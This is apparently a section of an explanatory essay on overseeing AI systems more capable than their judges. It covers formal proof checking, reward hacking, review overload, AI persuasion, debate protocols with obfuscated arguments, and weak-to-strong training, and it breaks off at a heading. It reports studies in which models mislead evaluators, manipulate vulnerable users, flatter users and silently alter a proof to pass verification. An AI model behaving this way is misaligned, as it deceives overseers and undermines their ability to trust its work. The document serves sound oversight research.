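Mathematics is the best case for checking. In Lean, the formal language that OpenAI used for many of its proofs, a statement describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems under fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

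Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether the author is a student or a superintelligence, so a wider capability gap doesn't weaken this part of the check. The kernel could have a bug, which a very capable system might find and exploit, but people can reduce that risk by running the proof through a second checker that somebody else wrote. They also have to make sure the proof adds no convenient axioms and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. A computer can check for both.

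People must still decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that the natural numbers a and b are equal has only stated that a is no larger than b. Lean might then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The method saves people effort because checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof. But the person doing it has to understand the subject, and a definition can depend on hundreds of others.

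The alternative is for experts to read the proof. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. By August it had added a machine check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean proof of each result, written by the model. The document is 249 pages long, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) by the software company noze. Experts who read it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect this, because a missing citation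 doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

### The written proof and the Lean proof

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the problem, then 17 translating the result into Lean and verifying it. Checking, including the translation, took about a fifth as long as finding the solution.

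The check covered the Lean proof, though, and mathematicians were reading a paper in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of how the two can differ. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x = 0, although the original expression is 1 there. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that Lean had verified the faulty argument.

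Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere the written proof and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen says he believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

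They also prove that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the containment proof, this result is about all possible cases, so it doesn't rule out a careful translation of one particular paper. More important for oversight, they point out that Lean can confirm that a theorem is true while the explanation people learn from contains errors. Anyone who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate steps elsewhere can't rely on the Lean check unless somebody has compared the Lean proof with the written one.

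### What mathematicians found in the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was much bigger and only partly formalised. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results in 372 groups. It also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

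OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, bringing the total withdrawn or revised to 17, or 2.4%. The true error rate could be much higher, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in two days.

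Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean verification. Several mathematicians had trouble reading the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematician also asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it called at least one of the best-known results a serious hallucination. That verdict needs checking too, because the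 older model may have failed to follow the argument.

Outsiders cannot yet check some results. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A physicist checking ten pages a day would need almost four months to go through it once.

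All this concerns mathematics, which has an exact standard of correctness and a program that can apply it. Mathematicians who had a Lean proof could be confident of the theorem even if they found the paper unreadable, but without one they had to read the paper. An overseer of a system that gave advice on economic policy would always have to read the argument, because no program could check that the advice was correct.

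### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

A judge who is usually right can still approve more wrong answers than correct ones when the task is hard. Suppose she approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If half of a system's answers are correct, about 83% of those she approves will be correct. If the problems get harder and only 1% of the answers are correct, fewer than 5% of those she approves will be correct. Her judgement is as good as before, but wrong answers now far outnumber correct ones.

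Training makes this worse because it changes the answers the system gives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the main system to get high scores from it. At first, the easiest way to score better may be to give better answers, but later it may be easier to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for instance by writing longer or more confident answers.

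Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have been too expensive for so many experiments, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in their place to define the true score. They used its outputs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as imperfect judges. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

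The curves had a simple shape. Let d be a measure of how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). One method they tested was to generate n answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. For this method, the true score was close to

R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how useful the judge's score is at first and β reflects how quickly its mistakes take over. The true score is highest at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. To take invented values, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best point is d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, which corresponds to picking from about 24 million, the winner would be no better on average than the first answer the system gave. For reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

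A larger reward model trained on more data gave a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the optimised system is more relevant to the capability gap. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but it did not go wrong noticeably sooner. This is mildly encouraging, though both models are tiny by current standards and neither could have set out to deceive its judge.

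Developers can stop training early, but to find where the true score peaks they have to measure it, at least on a sample. They can also use several reward models and trust only the answers that all of them score highly. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this reduces the problem without eliminating it, since reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. A committee of human judges with similar educations might have the same weakness.

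In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to people. They trained models by standard methods on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing short programs, and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the evaluators more likely to approve the models' answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

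The trained models had learned to make errors harder to see, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. On the reading task, they picked out or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent arguments for false answers. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try but failed more thorough ones. A technique that had detected deliberately planted deception by examining a model's internal activity did not work on these models.

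These models were small, with around 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators would have made fewer mistakes with more time. A later paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Spot checks of conversations with typical users would probably have missed the manipulation.

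A milder version occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company withdrew it within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update had done well in its standard tests, although some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users complained at once because the flattery was so crude. A more capable system could presumably learn subtler ways to please people, which would be less likely to cause complaints.

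### More work than reviewers can read

Even a perfect judge can check only what she has time to read. In software development, one person usually proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company with a "2x" productivity mandate, where AI came to write about 90% of these changes. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

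These proportions are easier to follow with a made-up starting point of 1,000 changes a week, 100 reviewers and half an hour per review:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 890 | 2,108 |
| Changes that nobody reviewed | 110 | 992 |
| Weekly hours of review per reviewer | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Each reviewer does over 50% more work, yet the number of changes without a human review still grows ninefold. Reviewing everything would take each of them more than ten hours a week. At their original 4.5 hours a week, they would have covered about 43% of the changes. The real shortfall may be larger, because AI-written changes were about 56% longer and took about 20% more time to get from first review to approval.

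The company handled the extra work mostly by bypassing human reviewers. The share of changes that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. AI-written changes were accepted as often as others after He and colleagues adjusted for size and author. That could mean the code was just as good, or that busy reviewers were less strict.

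This is one company, but similar signs appear elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, reports that most changes made by a person working with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, describes what happens as output keeps growing. If people can review c changes a week and a system produces r of them, where r is larger than c, the reviewed share is c/r. Suppose a fraction p of changes have a serious problem and a review catches such a problem with probability q. The number that get through is then

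p(r − cq)

In the example above, c is 2,108. If 5% of the changes have a problem and a review catches 80% of them, about 71 problems a week get through. If output rises another tenfold with the same reviewers, they read fewer than 7% of the changes and nearly 1,500 problems get through. Gholinejad applies his model only to changes based on outdated information, and he has a stake in the conclusion because his paper also presents a tool for checking every change mechanically. The arithmetic still holds if problems stay equally common, but a more capable system might cause far fewer accidental ones.

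The model also assumes that the chance of catching a problem stays constant. With a superintelligence it would probably fall too, because reviewers would understand less of what they read. Hiring more people would help with the volume but not with the lack of understanding. Developers could limit the system to the pace of its reviewers, but they would lose much of the benefit of having it. They could instead hand most of the reviewing to other AI systems, but they would then have to find out whether those systems are trustworthy.

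Leaving a human reviewer nominally in charge may be worse than admitting that nobody is checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. A reviewer who has seven hours to do ten hours of work is in roughly that position.

### How easily people can be talked round

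Another problem is that a system arguing for its own answer may be better at persuading a judge than she is at resisting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this so far, with four experiments involving 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted about something else.

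The human persuaders had every encouragement. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
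| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their results was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

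The experts did tie with the AI when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write at about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

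In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The most worrying result for human judges is that participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. An overseer who relies on her general impression of a system that can make 37 claims in 15 minutes will be judging mostly how much it said.

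The experiments don't show how often a trained overseer would approve a wrong answer. The participants were volunteers in an online survey who gave opinions on policies that have no agreed right answer, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. An overseer could take days over a decision, look up each claim, and refuse to discuss the matter with the system. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, though this would do little to help an overseer who had already approved something irreversible.

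The value of limiting how much a system may say is easy to overstate, even though the precaution seems simple. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a superintelligence might find better methods than piling up facts. A short message also gives an honest system less room to explain itself. In the experiments, participants heard only one side, with nobody to point out which of the 37 claims were false. Debate between AI systems is meant to provide an opponent who would do this.

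## Letting AI systems argue before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate game between two AI systems. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes.

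Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each side has a reason to raise the strongest objection it knows.

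Debate is mainly a training method. Developers would have a system debate a copy of itself many times and reward whichever copy won, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing itself. Neither copy has to lie, and both may give the same answer. If honest answers are the easiest to defend, the system should learn to give them, and users could then take its first answer without a debate. The proposal therefore depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

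### From a long claim to one small step

Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can tell whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

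| Splits so far | Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 4 | 960–1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

Alice eventually has to claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets exactly 143, and Bob wins. The judge has checked ten additions and one number out of 1,024. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false figure to choose. Even a range of about a trillion numbers needs only 40 splits.

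Irving and colleagues proved that the same idea works for a very large class of questions. Their theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, the technical name for the "reasonable time" allowed for checking an NP certificate. Alone, this judge can settle only fairly easy questions. If one system gives it evidence, it can also settle NP questions, such as the one about Sudoku. If two systems argue before it for enough turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

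Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is a good illustration. To work out whether Black can force a win, a computer might have to examine more games than there are atoms in the universe. But if Alice plays Black, Bob plays White and neither ever makes a mistake, a single game gives the answer. A novice can judge it by checking the rules and counting the score. In the general case, Alice wins with perfect play if

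there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice is right. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake on the last small step. Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy for what real systems and people might do. In their one experiment, an AI judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it did not.

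### Errors that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. If he knows only that the total is wrong, he can't lead the judge to the error.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. They found ways to stop several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. But they found no remedy for another, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater spreads an error over so many steps that neither side can find it.

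Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could always identify the false one could factor the number by trying different values of X. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, but they believe less obvious arguments of this kind exist for all the physics questions they studied.

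To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater looks for a claim that would support its answer and that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After enough steps, the argument probably contains a false assumption that makes the wrong answer follow, but the debater doesn't know which one it is.

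If an argument has 10,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge can check only 20 at random, she will find the false one in about one of every 500 debates. The honest debater can tell her only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and in both cases the judge will almost always find nothing wrong in the steps she checks.

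A wider capability gap probably makes obfuscation easier. A human expert may have good grounds, from years of experience, for 90% confidence in a claim but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A superintelligence might rely on concepts that no person has. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when a system's own reasoning is short, the version that people could judge may be too long for the system to produce. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might verify arguments too large for a person to check alone, but only if those arguments were small compared with the computing used in training.

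### Rules for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out all her reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a faulty step, and a person judges only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the task, even against an opponent with unlimited resources. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is. For example, if a system drafted a 300-page contract, a lawyer might have to judge only a few sentences of it.

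Bob can find the error because he can check every step. But the method works only for answers that people could verify themselves, given enough time, so it gives up much of the original promise of debate. The debaters must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step.

In 2025 the same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require anyone to write out the whole argument. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong. An honest estimator can answer an obfuscated argument by giving estimates that the prover can't show to be wrong, without finding the false step. This works if the claim can be split so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole.

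Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and that the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does. Their own protocol, published in October, still needs stability, but its guarantee applies to each question separately, and an honest debater can follow the same strategy against any opponent.

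Their example is a claim that the judge would accept if most of the published papers on the subject were sound and supported it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify. If there is no majority, at most 49 qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of choosing one that doesn't qualify. If Alice had claimed that exactly 50 papers qualified, a single error would have overturned the majority, and Bob would have had to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive to error, and Alice loses if he can show this.

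A claim about one paper may need splitting again. With three levels like this one, Bob has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim simple enough for a person to judge. Repeating the debate about 190 times would then catch a lie with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million. In general, with d levels and a 1/ρ chance at each, the number of debates needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

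The stability requirement excludes arguments in which every step has to be right. A proof that depends on 1,000 lemmas fails if any one of them is false, so Bob could object to it and win even if the proof were valid. In mathematics, Lean can often check the proof instead. No comparable tool exists for checking an argument that a power station is safe because each of 1,000 precautions will work.

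### One AI system and one human checker

Two debaters may not always be necessary. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a single powerful prover that she doesn't trust. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies such proofs for computations that rely on human judgement. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), this method, like the debate protocols, treats those judgements as defining the correct answer. Their own method allows for a person who makes mistakes.

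In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule that an AI system produced has any clashes. She picks requirements at random and compares each with the records for speakers and rooms. However persuasively the system explains the schedule, only her checks count as evidence. If the schedule breaks one in five of its requirements, 14 random checks have about a 96% chance of exposing it. If it breaks one in 1,000, the chance is about 1.4%, so she would probably miss the problem, much as a judge would probably miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

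Each extra check also gives her another chance to make a mistake. If she gets each one right 98% of the time and rejects the schedule at the first failed check, her chance of accepting a good schedule after 14 checks could be as low as 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still be more reliable than one big one for the same total effort, if splitting the work makes each check sufficiently easier. They tried the method with AI systems in both roles. Answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would check the answers.

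### Experiments in which experts hold the answers

To check a weak judge's verdicts, researchers need tasks that are too hard for her but have known answers. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, provides such tasks. Non-experts supervise an AI system more capable than they are, while experts who take no part in the supervision know the correct answers. If help from AI brings the non-experts' verdicts close to the experts', the method has worked for a capability gap of that size. Samuel Bowman and colleagues began testing the idea with question-answering tasks in 2022. Sandwiching can't measure how well supervision works once the system is more capable than the experts too.

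Several early debate experiments put the judge at a disadvantage to the debaters by hiding a text from the judge. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer difficult questions about long passages. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with longer debates than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong AI systems helped both human and AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate.

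Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. That is useful, but it doesn't show that judges can follow better reasoning than their own.

### People improved, but most AI judges did not

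In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

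The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want it below .05.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.61% | .028 |
| People, debate on a related topic | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
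| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | <.01 |

Debate helped people, but the result is modest. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. Random guessing would get about 46 right, and chance could explain the difference between that and 53. The group also started below 50%, so its score might have risen somewhat if people had answered twice without a debate. The consultancy group's score showed no such rise, but it had started at 51%.

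Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transferred to related topics. Their evidence is that participants who read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same subject scored 58.43%, almost the same as those who answered the question debated. The data don't support the claim of transfer. The comparison with chance gave p = 1.0, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups, about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, is too wide to show that they performed alike.

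Combining several people's verdicts was more promising. When small groups voted after the debate, with more confident members' votes weighted more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.83% to 65.28%. Human judges gained nothing from discussing the debate with one another.

The AI judges were still much more accurate than the people in most cases. They had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate and were more likely to be confused by it. In other tests, the researchers told AI judges to begin with a particular belief, true or false. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Weaker AI judges can therefore benefit from debate, but they showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effect depended heavily on the model.

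### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results from AI judges in May, using a different kind of debate. One system proposed a solution to a problem, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker system then judged whether the solution was correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

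They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 |
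| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for code fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairs, judges became less likely to approve wrong solutions. This is especially useful in training, where approving a wrong solution rewards the system for bad work.

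Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. The judges in the last two pairs often just summarised the critic. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

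Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases, so further argument made almost no difference. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not produce the same benefit as a critic, even though it used as much computing.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In Carro's experiment, one debater always had to defend the false statement, so a judge learned nothing from the disagreement itself. The critics in the May study were free to agree, so their disagreement was evidence. Its judges could also test an objection to a program or a puzzle by working through an example, whereas a judge who reads two conflicting accounts of aviation history can only decide which sounds more plausible. Debate seems to help an AI judge when it provides both information the judge lacks and a way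 to check it.

That makes the May result less reassuring about overseeing a superintelligence. The successful judges scored within three points of their critics at classifying solutions, so they were largely adopting the verdict of a better-informed system. Nobody had trained the critics to win by misleading the judge. If a critic had learned to do so, a judge who relied on it this way could have become less accurate.

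### Whether the truth has an advantage

If a judge sides with the truth 55% of the time after two equally capable debaters have made their best cases, a majority vote of 101 such judges, deciding independently, would be right about 84% of the time. At 45%, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time, so adding judges would make the verdict worse. Training has a similar threshold. A system rewarded for winning has a reason to tell the truth if honesty wins more often than lying, and a reason to lie otherwise.

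Khan found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which suggests that honest debaters had the advantage in those experiments. Research on debate training is at an early stage. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study found that debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another study found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

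Some evidence also suggests that truth has no advantage in debate. Carro's team had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, after giving some of the copies false beliefs. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. More varied panels reversed the pattern. Human judges may not be much more reliable, since participants in the persuasion experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones, though they heard no opposing debater.

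As the capability gap grows, debaters get better at explaining the truth if they are honest and at misleading the judge if they are not. The theorems don't show which improvement matters more, because they assume that the judge gets the last step right. Using two copies of the same system keeps the debaters evenly matched but doesn't make the judge more capable. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work if the judge's ability was above some threshold, and that only experiments could show whether people were above it.

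They also described how a judge might fall short. If Alice makes a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob's best refutation may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. A correct argument might also use a method of reasoning that people haven't discovered. Someone who had never heard of probability would have trouble judging a statistical argument, and might reasonably reject the method when it came from a debater trying to win. Splitting the argument into smaller steps would not help if the smallest step still depended on that method.

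## Training a strong system with a weaker teacher

Debate is meant to improve an overseer's judgements before anyone relies on them. Another approach is to train the system on her judgements even though some will be wrong, and hope that it learns what she was trying to teach without learning her mistakes. When this works, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms its teacher, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization.

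### The experiment and the performance gap

OpenAI's superalignment team introduced the method. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model to stand in for the human overseer and a large one to stand in for the superintelligence. Both had already been through pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The experiment then had three steps:

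1. The researchers trained the small model on a task using the correct answers, then had it label new examples. This model is the teacher.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best they would expect from the student.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the teacher's score to the ceiling that the student covers:

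PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model, which learned from the correct answers, has a PGR of 1. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still be wrong 10% of the time.

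### Results by task

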